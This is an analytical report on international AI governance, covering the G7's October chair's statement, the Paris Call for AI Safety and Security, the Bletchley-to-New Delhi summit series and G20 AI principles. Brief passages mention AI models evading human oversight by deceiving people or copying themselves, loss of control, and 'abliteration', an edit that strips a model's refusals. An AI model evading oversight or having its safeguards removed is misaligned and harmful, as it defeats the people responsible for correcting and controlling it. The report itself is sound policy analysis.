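The G7 digital ministers met online on 20 October to follow up on Evian, about a month later than Macron had planned. France's minister for AI and digital affairs chaired the meeting, and the United States took part. The talks on AI security produced only a chair's statement. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026), in *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明*, describes the statement in detail, using the Japanese government's provisional translation.

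The statement covers the risks that the leaders had left out of their growth statement in June. One group of risks comes from the models themselves, through cybersecurity problems and unintended behaviour that could lead to a loss of control. The other comes from malicious people who might use a model to carry out cyberattacks or develop chemical, biological or radiological capabilities. Ministers discussed measures that developers could take at every stage of a model's life, including before release. The statement also calls for G7 members to coordinate in identifying risks and sharing information about incidents.

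The October statement is more cautious about institutions than Canada's proposal. It recommends drawing on existing work by the OECD, standards organisations, the Hiroshima reporting framework and an international network of government bodies that measure and evaluate advanced AI. This suits Japan, which can continue to promote the Hiroshima process it started. At the meeting, Japan's minister offered to use the Friends Group to spread the G7's values and to cooperate with other members on risk assessment.

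The main new idea was a dedicated high-level group to coordinate the G7's response, for example when a serious problem with a frontier model developed quickly. The ministers considered this as one of several options but did not decide to set it up. The G7 already has four relevant groups, made up of or linked to digital ministries, national cybersecurity agencies, financial authorities and foreign ministries. If a model found a dangerous flaw in banking software used in several countries, all four might have to act, and the senior officials in the new group could decide who does what.

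Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea joined the October meeting only for its other subject, the protection of minors. France proposed an international platform for scientific cooperation on the risks that young people face online. The details are still under discussion, so the five countries have a chance to influence the platform from the beginning, which they did not have in the talks on frontier models.

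This was a step back from May, when guests joined the digital ministers' discussion of safe AI. In its press material for that meeting, the French government called their participation an important innovation and said that digital challenges went far beyond the G7's borders. Of the five countries left out of the October security talks, all but Egypt had been guests in May.

The change may have had a practical reason. Officials can discuss safe AI in general terms with a dozen governments, but information about an unpatched software flaw is dangerous if it leaks. However, much of what the chair's statement describes, such as the measures a developer can take before release, is not secret. France could have invited the partners to that part of the discussion and discussed particular incidents only with the members.

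### The Paris Call

Macron convened another meeting on 9 November, at the Élysée Palace and by video, with about fifty leaders, executives and researchers. This one produced a signed text, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which was open to governments outside the G7. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) gives the first list of signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.

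Four of the seven G7 countries have therefore signed, and the United States, Germany and Italy have not. None of the five Evian partners is on either list. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting but his government did not sign. Google, Meta and China did not sign either.

The first ten companies to sign included all but one of the nine that London Mercury names in connection with the June session at Evian. The exception was Google DeepMind. The other two signatories were Microsoft and Hugging Face. Black Forest Labs and Domyn signed, although their home governments, Germany and Italy, did not. Sakana AI appears on the Canadian list of signatories but not on the Dutch one.

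The signatories promised more than the G7 leaders had in June. Developers agreed to disclose the known risks of their models and to have ways to shut a model down, even during training or when only their own staff are using it. They also agreed to support independent testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Governments promised secure channels for whistleblowers, and both sides agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format. The signatories also acknowledged the danger of "abliteration", a technique for editing a model so that it no longer refuses harmful requests.

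The Paris Call sets no common limit on the risk a model may pose. Stanciuc reports that CeSIA said the call lacked teeth. Signatories promised "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, but this requires little of a developer in a country without such standards.

The wording of the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) seems to have changed as the governments published it. The copy on the Canadian prime minister's website lists transparency, incident reporting and risk management as urgent priorities. The Élysée and Dutch copies add "verification". Governments that want outsiders to check developers' claims could use that word in later talks, though the text does not specify who would do the checking.

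The Paris Call contains no trusted partners scheme. The signatories want AI to be "widely available to all", but they did not ask the United States to guarantee access or say what should happen if it cuts off a model again. On institutions, they agreed only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help", so Canada's board and the G7's high-level group remain proposals.

### A forum that can act, or a closed circle?

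The countries involved changed from one step to the next:

| Step | United States | Other G7 countries | The five partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI session at Evian, 17 June | Took part | All took part | All took part |
| Growth statement, June | Agreed | All agreed | Egypt, Kenya and South Korea supported it |
| Ministers' talks on AI security, 20 October | Took part | All took part | Not included |
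| Paris Call, 9 November | Took part in the meeting, did not sign | Canada, France, Japan and the United Kingdom signed | None signed |

Supporters of the G7 can point out that it brings together the companies that build frontier models, the government with the most power over those models and several of that government's closest allies. Few other forums could have discussed an American export order with the American president and the head of the affected company within a week. The chair's statement similarly describes a distinctive role for the G7 in coordinating like-minded states. A small group can also keep a secret, which matters if members are to warn one another about dangerous flaws.

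So far, however, the forum has mostly held discussions. In the four months after the order, the G7 produced one paragraph in a statement on growth and a chair's statement that lists options. The United States acted alone in making the decision that most affected who could use frontier models. It treated the other G7 members as outsiders, giving France no more say than Kenya over access to Fable 5.

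The opposite reading is that the G7 has become a closed group that brings in other countries for uncontroversial subjects but discusses security without them. The October meeting fits this reading well. Macron had said in June that the G7 and its partners coordinated the summit's work "from start to finish", but four months later the partners had no part in the follow-up on frontier AI. France nevertheless recognised in the October statement that the risks of these models were global. For example, a flaw that a model finds in common banking software threatens customers both in G7 countries such as Italy and in countries outside the group such as Egypt.

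The group is not completely closed, though. Kenya and South Korea were founding members of the international evaluation network that the October statement recommends using, so they have another way to take part in technical testing work. The Paris Call remains open to new signatories, and Bahrain and Sierra Leone joined it though neither is a G7 member or an Evian partner. The five partners may also have had their own reasons not to sign.

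Macron described the partner countries as "other democracies", but Egypt's president is a former army chief who took power after a coup in 2013, and Bahrain is a monarchy in which the king appoints the government. France seems to have chosen countries for their regional weight or their willingness to cooperate. A platform of democracies chosen in this way could include useful partners, but France would find it harder to justify leaving out others on democratic grounds. The platform would also leave out China, even though France had included China in a videoconference with the G7 and its partners on economic imbalances on 11 June.

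France and Canada are partly choosing between American participation and firmer promises. The October talks included the United States and ended with a statement that committed no other government. The Paris Call contains firmer promises, but they have not been made by the American government, which is the one that can switch off the models. A more modest step would be for the G7 to warn its partners about serious incidents as soon as the flaw has been repaired, which would require neither a new organisation nor the release of secret information.

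## What changed as the AI summits begun at Bletchley Park admitted more countries?

Twenty-eight countries and the EU signed the first declaration of the AI summit series at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Eighty-nine countries have endorsed the fourth, from New Delhi in February 2026. Over the same period, the declarations went from warning of "catastrophic" harm to not using the word "risk". The order of events suggests that this shift came from the hosts' own plans and the change of government in Washington more than from the newcomers caring less about safety.

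Because each host chooses its own guests, the range of countries varied from summit to summit.

| Summit | Whom the host invited | Who signed | What the main text says about severe risks | Lasting body or report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, UK, November 2023 | 27 other countries and the EU | All of them, including China | AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | International AI Safety Report |
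| Seoul, South Korea, with the UK, May 2024 | A similar group for ministers, and ten countries and the EU for leaders | Ministers from 27 countries and the EU, but not China | Names help with weapons and evasion of human control, and plans risk thresholds | Network of AI safety institutes |
| Paris, France, with India, February 2025 | More than 100 countries | About 60 countries, including China but not the US or UK | Nothing specific | Current AI, a foundation for public-interest AI |
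| New Delhi, India, February 2026 | More than 100 countries | 89 countries, the EU and a UN agency, including the US, UK and China | Nothing | Several voluntary platforms |

### Bletchley Park: China and an inner circle

China was the British government's most contested guest. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, argued that a serious AI strategy had to at least try to involve all the leading AI powers. China attended and signed the summit's declaration, as did about a dozen Global South countries, including Brazil, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The signatories promised to support an "internationally inclusive" network of research on frontier AI safety. New Zealand joined the declaration in October 2024, according to the UK government.

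On the second day, the UK brought together a smaller group of leaders, from ten countries and the EU, with the heads of AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. They discussed how governments and developers could test new models, a more practical subject than the declaration's general warnings. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the participants. China, India, Brazil and the African countries were not among them, so the series had a smaller inner group from the start.

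The most durable result of the Bletchley summit is the International AI Safety Report. The British government asked the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead an international panel of experts, who summarise the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what harm it could cause and how well safeguards work. The report doesn't recommend policies, which makes it easier for governments that disagree about regulation to support it. An interim version appeared before the Seoul summit. The first full edition followed on 29 January 2025, just before the Paris summit, and the second came out shortly before the one in New Delhi. The United States withheld its support from the second edition.

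### Seoul: thresholds and a network of institutes

South Korea and the UK co-hosted the second summit. The leaders met by video on 21 May 2024, with the same ten countries and the EU as on the second day at Bletchley. Their declaration, reproduced in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), calls safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals". The UK had called the Bletchley meeting the AI Safety Summit, so the agenda began to widen while the membership was still small.

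The ministers met the next day and agreed on the most specific text on severe risks that the series has produced. They identified two kinds of dangerous capability. A model might give meaningful help to terrorists or other non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers planned to work with companies and researchers on thresholds at which such capabilities would pose severe risks without adequate safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. Sixteen companies also made their own safety commitments in Seoul.

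Brazil, China and Ireland had signed at Bletchley but did not sign the ministers' statement, while Mexico and New Zealand were new signatories. China still sent representatives to Seoul and took part in the talks on safety, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The British account gives no reason why China did not sign.

In Seoul, the leaders also issued a statement of intent to link the public institutes that test advanced AI. Institutes and offices from Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK, the US and the European Commission launched the network in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) set itself four tasks: research on risks and capabilities, common practices for testing, shared ways of interpreting test results, and help for other countries that want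 to take part. Kenya is the only African member. China and India, which have strong AI industries, are not members.

In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members renamed their network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a renewed focus on the science of measurement, and links public trust in AI to AI adoption. The UK became the network's coordinator. Britain and the United States had already removed "safety" from the names of their own institutes that year, renaming them the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, respectively.

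The network's purpose narrowed along with its name, though it still works on dangerous capabilities. In 2024 the institutes wanted to help society understand the risks of advanced AI and suggest solutions. The network's first guide to best practice, completed in 2026, is more technical. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), it advises outside evaluators on choosing tests, drawing out a model's full abilities, making results comparable and keeping records. Canada's institute wrote separately about which details evaluators should keep secret, such as test data on chemical or biological weapons. The members plan to work on AI agents next.

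Better measurement helps safety, since governments can't apply a threshold if two laboratories get different results from the same model. But the guide explains how to run a test well. Someone else still has to decide which result should stop a release, which the Seoul ministers had intended to help with.

### Paris: a wider agenda and two refusals

France held the third summit, the AI Action Summit, on 10 and 11 February 2025. Prime Minister Modi of India co-chaired it with President Macron. According to the summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), participants came from more than 100 countries and included many people from outside government.

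The agenda covered the future of work, culture, innovation, the environment and AI in the public interest, with safety included under the broader heading of trust. Some preparation took place in smaller groups, such as the working group on governance that the officials Singh and Verdier led for India and France and describe in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*. In that group, 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations met for seven months to map the field and find points of consensus. It included about as many governments as the Bletchley summit.

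The final statement called for open, inclusive, ethical and safe AI, and for wider access to it. It praised the earlier summits' work on safety but described no severe risks and included none of the thresholds that ministers had planned in Seoul. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* counts 61 countries and regional blocs as signatories, while the Law Gazette counts 62, made up of 60 national governments, the EU and the African Union.

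The United Kingdom and the United States both refused to sign the declaration. In a letter to a member of the House of Lords, the minister Twycross (2025) wrote that the British government agreed with much of it and had signed agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the same summit. But she wrote that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. The security objection fits Britain's earlier interest in dangerous capabilities. Refusing also kept Britain aligned with its closest ally, but the letter doesn't show whether that influenced the decision.

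The American government gave no official reasons for refusing to sign the declaration, according to the Law Gazette. CSIS reports that the government disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity and diversity. Vice President JD Vance gave the administration's general view in a speech to the summit, warning that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry", according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. He also said that he had not come to talk about AI safety. His speech suggests that the United States would have rejected the stronger security language Britain wanted, so France probably could not have satisfied both countries.

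*What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that people who work on AI safety had expected France to respect the process begun at Bletchley even if its priorities differed. It adds that several other countries from that process also refused to sign. One list of 58 signatory countries omits Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye, though a missing signature may mean only that a government was slow or absent. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the Paris summit a "missed opportunity".

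The Paris summit produced new organisations. Nine governments, including India, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria, backed Current AI, which funds public datasets and open-source tools. France endowed it with $400 million. A separate coalition on AI and the environment began with 11 countries and 37 companies. These organisations may well be of more practical use to developing countries than summit text on loss of control of AI.

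### New Delhi: many signatures on a light text

India hosted the next summit in February 2026. It was the first of the series in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). India changed the summit's name again, to the AI Impact Summit, and organised it around "people, planet and progress". Delegations came from more than 100 countries.

The declaration's 91 endorsements come from 89 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. The Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists twelve African countries, compared with three at Bletchley. It also includes governments in open conflict with one another, such as Russia and Ukraine, and Iran and Israel. The United States and the United Kingdom signed this time.

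They could sign because the declaration asks for very little. It describes its own outcomes or other measures as "voluntary" ten times, and promises to respect national sovereignty. Governments mostly "take note of" or "recognize" the results, which does not oblige them to use any of them. The main ones are:

- a charter on wider access to computing power and other AI resources
- a collection of AI projects that other countries can copy
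- the Trusted AI Commons, a shared library of technical tools, tests and good practices
- a network linking scientific institutions that use AI
- guidance on retraining workers and on energy-efficient AI

One of the seven working groups preparing for the summit was on "safe and trusted AI". The corresponding heading in the declaration is "Secure and Trusted AI", and neither "safety" nor "risk" appears anywhere in the text. The governments say that understanding "potential security aspects" remains important and recognise the value of voluntary measures led by industry. They do not mention the network of institutes or the International AI Safety Report, even though the report's second edition had just appeared.

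The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised draft of 10 February, already contains this passage in the same words. Officials had evidently settled it at least nine days before the leaders met, and the leaders did not weaken it. Earlier drafts might show whether anyone had asked for stronger language.

Companies made two further voluntary pledges, called the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Under one, frontier developers and Indian companies will gather evidence on how people use AI, to help governments understand its effects on jobs, skills and productivity, according to the Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit*. The other concerns testing how well models work in more languages and local settings. Such testing is relevant to safety because a safeguard that works in English may fail in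 Hindi or Swahili.

### The plans for Geneva

Switzerland will host the fifth summit at the Palexpo exhibition centre in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. Swissinfo (2026) reports that the United Arab Emirates will host the next one in 2028, and that Switzerland is preparing the Geneva summit with the Emirates.

The theme of the 2027 Geneva summit is "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) sets two priorities: using AI for prosperity and progress for all, and fostering "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". The second priority brings the word "safe" back into the official programme, but "safe" here describes how people use AI and could leave out how companies build it. The office says it has kept the framework open enough to take account of new developments.

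The Swiss government appointed Fabiola Gianotti, who directed the particle physics laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025, to lead preparations for the 2027 Geneva summit. Many governments share the cost of CERN's research, so her experience there is useful if the summit is to produce joint scientific work. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) estimates that the main event will cost about 6 million Swiss francs. Sponsors may contribute, but the government says they will not influence the agenda or the political results. It wants partnerships, initiatives and joint approaches that last beyond the summit. Neither Swiss announcement mentions a rule for inviting countries or promises a declaration.

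When Switzerland's president, Guy Parmelin, announced in New Delhi that Geneva would host the 2027 summit, he said it would concentrate on international law and urged smaller nations to "organise" so that a few powers would not control AI governance, according to BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host*. International law is not one of the two priorities published in August. The participation of developing countries has remained prominent, and in July the Swiss minister Albert Rösti named it as one of the subjects Switzerland wanted to stress. He also called for closer links between rules, science and practical uses (La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026)). A series of preparatory events, called Road to Geneva, is open to governments, businesses, researchers and civil society.

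### Did wider membership weaken attention to safety?

The numbers support this claim at first sight. The two summits with fewer than thirty signatory countries described severe risks, and the two with about sixty or more did not. A plausible reason is that a text that needs more governments' consent tends to keep only what none of them opposes. The Paris Call, which only nine governments backed at first, also suggests that a small and willing group can agree on firmer wording.

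However, the countries that joined later don't seem to be the reason the Paris statement left out severe risks. At Bletchley, Brazil, China, India, Kenya and Nigeria all accepted the warning about catastrophic harm. In Paris, the best-known objections came from two of the original participants, one of which thought the text too weak on security. At least 22 of the 28 Bletchley countries, including France, Germany and Japan, signed the Paris statement despite the omission.

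Groups that admitted no new members also changed their emphasis. The network of institutes had the same ten members when it dropped "safety" from its name as when it began, and the G7 moved from safeguards towards adoption without adding a country. This suggests that growing membership was not the main cause of the change at the summits.

The hosts' interests explain more of the change in emphasis. Digital Watch's *Geneva 2027 Summit and Switzerland's vision for AI* links each summit's emphasis to the character of its host, from existential risk at Bletchley to development and inclusion in New Delhi. Britain wanted to lead on AI safety and had the expertise to do it. France used its summit to announce more than 109 billion euros of investment. India presented its own AI models and wanted affordable access to computing power.

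Hosts also choose the guests, so a broad agenda can lead to a long guest list rather than result from one. France planned to discuss work, culture and the environment, so it had reason to invite many more governments and organisations than Britain had needed for a meeting about frontier models. The Seoul summit supports this reading, because South Korea added innovation and inclusivity to the agenda alongside safety with almost the same countries present.

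Donald Trump returned to office only three weeks before the Paris summit. By then, the French and Indian working group had been meeting for months and the agenda was largely in place, so his administration's views can explain why the United States refused to sign, but not why France chose the subjects it did.

By the time of the New Delhi summit, every host had to take those views into account. The declaration stressed voluntary measures, industry leadership and national sovereignty, which suited an administration that opposed international regulation, and it left out most of what had reportedly annoyed the Americans in Paris. India probably gave up some safety language, or never asked for it, to get the signatures of the United States and other major powers. This is an inference from the text, since the published draft does not record which government requested what.

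A more reassuring explanation, that safety work moved to specialists, is only partly convincing. Experts write the safety report and public institutes compare tests, so leaders no longer have to discuss the technical details. A two-day summit is a poor place to design an evaluation, and both projects have continued regardless of what the declarations said. But leaders could still have supported the specialists in a single sentence, as the Seoul ministers did when they welcomed the interim report and looked forward to the final one. The New Delhi declaration mentions neither the report nor the institutes. Experts and institutes also can't commit a government to act on what they find.

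Four summits, each with a different host, are too few to separate these causes cleanly. The hosts' priorities best explain why the agenda widened, and American policy best explains why safety had become so hard to restore to the agenda by 2026. Having more countries probably made it harder to agree on detailed wording, but the hosts of the two larger summits seem to have had little interest in seeking it.

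### Proposals to repair the series

*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed plan. Its thirty authors include Bengio and researchers from Oxford, Tsinghua University and Google DeepMind. Shortly before the Paris summit, they warned that a wider agenda could pull the series away from the most advanced AI, a subject no other forum was devoted to.

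One proposal was to create two tracks with different members. In Track 1, leading AI countries would negotiate on the governance and safety of advanced AI, with the largest developers as members or observers. In Track 2, a much broader group would discuss how AI can serve the public. The criteria for joining Track 1 could include a country's AI capabilities, its legal authority over leading developers, its concentration of experts and its regulatory framework. Members would review the criteria periodically so that other countries could qualify later.

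The suggested Track 1 consists of the ten countries and the EU that met on the second day at Bletchley, plus China, India, the Netherlands, Spain and the United Arab Emirates. Adding China and India would correct the inner circle's most obvious weakness. But the list includes no African or Latin American country, not even Kenya, which belongs to the network of institutes.

Velasco and colleagues also wanted more continuity. Under their plan:

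- countries would bid to host, with the role rotating among regions and a decision two years ahead
- the previous, current and next hosts would plan together
- a small permanent team would keep records and track promises from one summit to the next
- ministers and technical experts would meet between the annual summits

Some of this has happened without the full structure. In February 2026, governments already knew that Switzerland would host in 2027 and the United Arab Emirates in 2028, and the two hosts agreed to cooperate. A permanent team would cost more, but at the Paris summit it could have asked what had happened to the Seoul thresholds.

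The memo itself raises many of the objections. A selective group may look elitist, and governments may struggle to agree on fair criteria for joining it. The line between advanced AI and everything else can be artificial, since the same model might help both a doctor and an attacker. Stricter rules would also limit the host's freedom to shape the summit, and that freedom is part of what persuades presidents and prime ministers to commit their time and prestige to one. The memo accepts that political will matters more than any particular design, but argues that the dangers of the most capable systems are distinct enough to need a dedicated track.

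A harder problem is that only Track 1 countries could host summits, choose the hosts, and set the agenda on advanced AI. The others would mainly discuss opportunities, although a dangerous model could harm their citizens just as badly. A country such as Nigeria, which signed the Bletchley warning, would lose its part in negotiations on the dangers it warned about. One remedy would be to give Track 2 countries a few rotating seats in Track 1, or at least the right to comment on its drafts.

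Separate tracks would not have solved the disagreement in Paris either, because a smaller group makes bargaining easier only if its members want an agreement. The United States and the United Kingdom would both have been in Track 1, and the United Kingdom wanted more on security while the United States opposed what it saw as excessive regulation.

Other proposals focus on widening participation. The *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap* (2026), a consultation report for the Swiss government from the ICT4Peace foundation, recommends preparing the summit through multilingual working groups, with regional events, online sessions and contributions from citizens. It says inclusion has to begin well before the summit. The Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* reports on a workshop where groups from five regions discussed the agenda, who should pay for participation and how to hold governments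 to their commitments.

An open invitation is of little use to a small ministry or charity that can't afford to travel to Geneva. Switzerland might also collect hundreds of contributions, only for officials to draft the text as before. ICT4Peace's respondents therefore asked for openness about who sets the agenda, how the host selects participants and how their contributions affect the result. Switzerland could publish all of this without a secretariat or new membership rules, though governments may be less frank in negotiations if they expect outsiders to trace each change to its author.

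## What do the G20, BRICS and the United Nations offer countries outside the G7?

A government invited to a G7 meeting can speak but can't amend the text. Many of the same governments negotiate as full members in the G20, the United Nations, BRICS (a group of large emerging economies) and an AI organisation that China founded in July 2026. What they can achieve there depends partly on the United States, where most of the leading AI developers are based. Of these four bodies, the United States belongs only to the G20 and the UN. In 2026 it used its G20 presidency to argue against new AI rules, and at the UN it voted against the members proposed for a new scientific panel on AI.

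### The G20 under Brazil and South Africa

Twelve of the G20's nineteen countries are outside the G7. The group works by consensus, so each of them can hold up wording it opposes. Each also gets a turn as host. Indonesia, India, Brazil and South Africa held the presidency one after another from 2022 to 2025. Carnegie Endowment (2025) finds that their summits shared several themes, which gave the G20's work some continuity and made the concerns of developing economies a normal part of it.

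Under India's presidency in 2023, the G20 also admitted the African Union as a permanent member, which raised the group's share of the world's population from 65 to 80 percent. Nigeria and Ghana, for example, have no seats of their own but now share the union's. A shared seat is less useful than a national one, since the union's 55 states must first agree on what to say.

Brazil's G20 presidency in 2024 treated AI mainly as a question of development and inequality. In their Rio de Janeiro declaration, the leaders recognised that the UN, alongside other forums, had a role in international cooperation on AI. South Africa went further in 2025 by creating a task force on AI, data governance and innovation. It also promoted an "AI for Africa" initiative to expand computing power, skills and data on the continent. Hosting the G20 lets a country put such a project on the agenda itself instead of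 asking for it as a G7 guest, as South Korea's finance minister did in May 2026 when he urged the G7 to support AI training.

The Council on Foreign Relations reports that the United States boycotted South Africa's G20 summit in Johannesburg in November 2025 and rejected key agreements during the year. The leaders of China and Russia also stayed away, and Argentina and Mexico sent lower-ranking delegations. Leaders and representatives of the other eighteen countries, the EU and the African Union still met and discussed AI among other subjects, according to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs (2025).

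### The Carolina Principles

The United States took over the G20 presidency on 1 December 2025 and made new technology one of its three themes. Its main AI meeting, for innovation ministers, took place in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1 and 2 September 2026. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, and Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, hosted it.

Before the G20 technology meeting, a White House official said the United States would press members not to set up new organisations to oversee AI, according to the Reuters report in Geo News' *US urges hands-off approach to AI regulation at G20 tech meeting* (2026). Stan (2026) points out in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern* that Washington wanted to prevent the creation of bodies that could write rules, and was not proposing rules of its own.

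This position suited the largest American AI companies, whose profits could suffer if rules delayed new models. The heads of OpenAI and the chip maker Nvidia were due to appear before the delegates, and Elon Musk spoke by video. The administration also had a strategic reason for it. Chinese models that anyone can download were gaining ground, and Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Reuters that this made it more urgent to keep other countries within the American technology "ecosystem". *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (Curi, 2026) reports that the administration wanted the world to follow its lead on AI policy while it was still divided over its own approach.

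Canada's delegation planned instead to ask countries to balance innovation with "public trust and safety", a government spokesperson said before the meeting.

The ministers agreed on a general statement and on *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (G20, 2026). The principles list 24 aims for governments, on research, on bringing inventions to market and on adoption. The aims on adoption matter most for regulation:

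- apply the existing rules for each sector to new technologies, where appropriate
- limit new regulation to "novel considerations" that existing law can't adequately address
- consider what people lose when adoption is delayed or does not happen

Washington therefore got the approach to rules that it wanted, but no explicit promise about institutions. Neither text tells members to avoid creating new regulators, although some press reports said the principles did. The nearest passage calls on members to "develop their own policies and preserve national sovereignty" while leaving room for international discussions. An American official could cite this against a global regulator, and a government could cite it in support of a national AI regulator, since setting one up would be developing its own policy.

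The result shows little sign of Canada's argument. The word "safety" does not appear in the principles and appears only once in the statement, where the G20 ministers discuss how AI could help trading partners compare test data. Both texts call repeatedly for "secure" and "trustworthy" technology, but neither mentions loss of control or the use of AI to make weapons. That same week, Stan reports, the chair of the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, told G20 finance ministers that cyberattacks using AI were the most immediate threat to financial stability. Three weeks later Canada took its idea for a technology stability board to the G7 instead.

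Developing countries obtained some useful wording. The principles support "domestic technological capabilities" and allow for different stages of development, which is hard to reconcile with the American aim of keeping others dependent on American technology. The ministers also encouraged helping developing countries run their intellectual property systems. But the texts include no funding, and all the cooperation they describe on skills and technology is voluntary. Other passages, such as a promise to address "unnecessary" requirements to store data locally, mainly help technology exporters.

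The European Union could accept all this because, under the principles, governments are to rely on existing legal frameworks, which now include the EU's detailed AI Act. The ministers take the same approach to copyright, mentioning both the consent of rights holders and legal exceptions but leaving each member to settle the matter through its own legal process.

#### Who agreed?

IANS (2026) reported Lutnick as saying that "all 20 countries" had agreed. That can't be quite right, because the G20 has nineteen countries and the United States had kept South Africa out of the year's work since the first sherpa meeting, which New Kerala's *US Launches "New G20" Amid Trump's Sharp Recalibration* describes. The texts are worded more carefully and cover only the "Ministers of the G20 who assembled in Chapel Hill", so an absent member could reasonably say that it had promised nothing.

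Press reports counted China and Russia among the supporters. This was a diplomatic success for the hosts, and the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026) quotes Lutnick calling it "a historic moment of unity". China's agreement does not seem to have changed opinion in its state media. 申's *卡罗来纳原则”藏着美国利己盘算* (2026), published on a Chinese state news portal on 11 September, accused the United States of hiding selfish calculations in the principles. China gave up little by signing, since it keeps full control of its own AI policy.

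According to the G20 Research Group, ministers at the meeting acknowledged the G20 AI Principles of 2019, which came from the OECD, in a separate text on jobs and skills called the AI Prosperity Objectives. A government that prefers the older principles, which refer to human rights and accountability, can still quote them.

### Preparations for the Miami summit

G20 leaders are due to meet at President Trump's Doral golf resort in Miami on 14 and 15 December. They may be asked to endorse the Carolina Principles, but the agenda for their declaration was still in dispute in the summer. The sherpas met in Washington on 29 and 30 June to work on the draft. According to two delegates cited in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (Patrick, 2026), the United States had pressed to remove language on poverty reduction, the energy transition and gender, and wanted to concentrate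 on immigration, transnational crime, terrorism, foreign investment and trade.

AI is not on that list, even though new technology is an official theme of the presidency. The delegates were anonymous and clearly unhappy with the hosts, and the draft may have changed substantially since June. If the leaders adopt a short text on AI, it will probably follow the wording from Chapel Hill, which their ministers have already accepted.

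The guest list for the 2026 G20 summit in Miami shows how much the host can change the group. South Africa, a G20 member, has not been invited. Poland, now one of the world's twenty largest economies, is due to have a more prominent place than the other guests. The Global Summitry Project's *G20 Miami 2026, Pre-Summit Discussion* lists the other eleven: five European countries (Spain, Ireland, Norway, Finland and the Netherlands), two Gulf states (the United Arab Emirates and Qatar), and Singapore, Uzbekistan, Kazakhstan and Azerbaijan. None of the twelve guests is from Africa or Latin America.

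Forty-two countries sent delegations to the G20 summit in Johannesburg, and the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, complained that the G20 had become "the G100", according to SAIIA's *The US G20 Presidency*. The smaller invitation list for the Miami summit also leaves out Ukraine, which had attended earlier summits as a guest. Ukraine's embassy in Washington confirmed the omission to Voice of America, according to The News International's *Ukraine faces a new diplomatic setback ahead of G20 summit* (2026).

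International organisations also lose their usual places at the United States' G20 summit. Fitzgerald and Massoud (2026), in *IMF, World Bank, UN and others not invited to G20 summit*, describe the omissions as part of an American effort to make the gathering smaller. *United States’ G20 summit sees an unexpected twist over IMF attendance* (The News International, 2026) attributes the news about the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank to people who spoke to Bloomberg. The omissions matter for AI because poorer countries rely on such organisations for technical advice and money.

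For countries outside the G7, the American presidency weakens the best argument for the G20, which is that a member normally has more security than a guest. South Africa lost its place within weeks of hosting the summit. The United Kingdom takes over in 2027 and could invite South Africa back. *Can Middle Powers Make the US-Led G20 Relevant?*, from the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, describes a workshop where one participant suggested that the American presidency might simply be a bridge between the Global South's ambitions and the British year. Some also think a narrower agenda will help the group, since leaders can't do much with dozens of subjects in two days.

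### The BRICS statement of 2025

BRICS takes its name from Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. By its summit in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025, it had added Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Iran and the United Arab Emirates. No G7 country is a member, so BRICS can agree on a text about AI without American or European consent.

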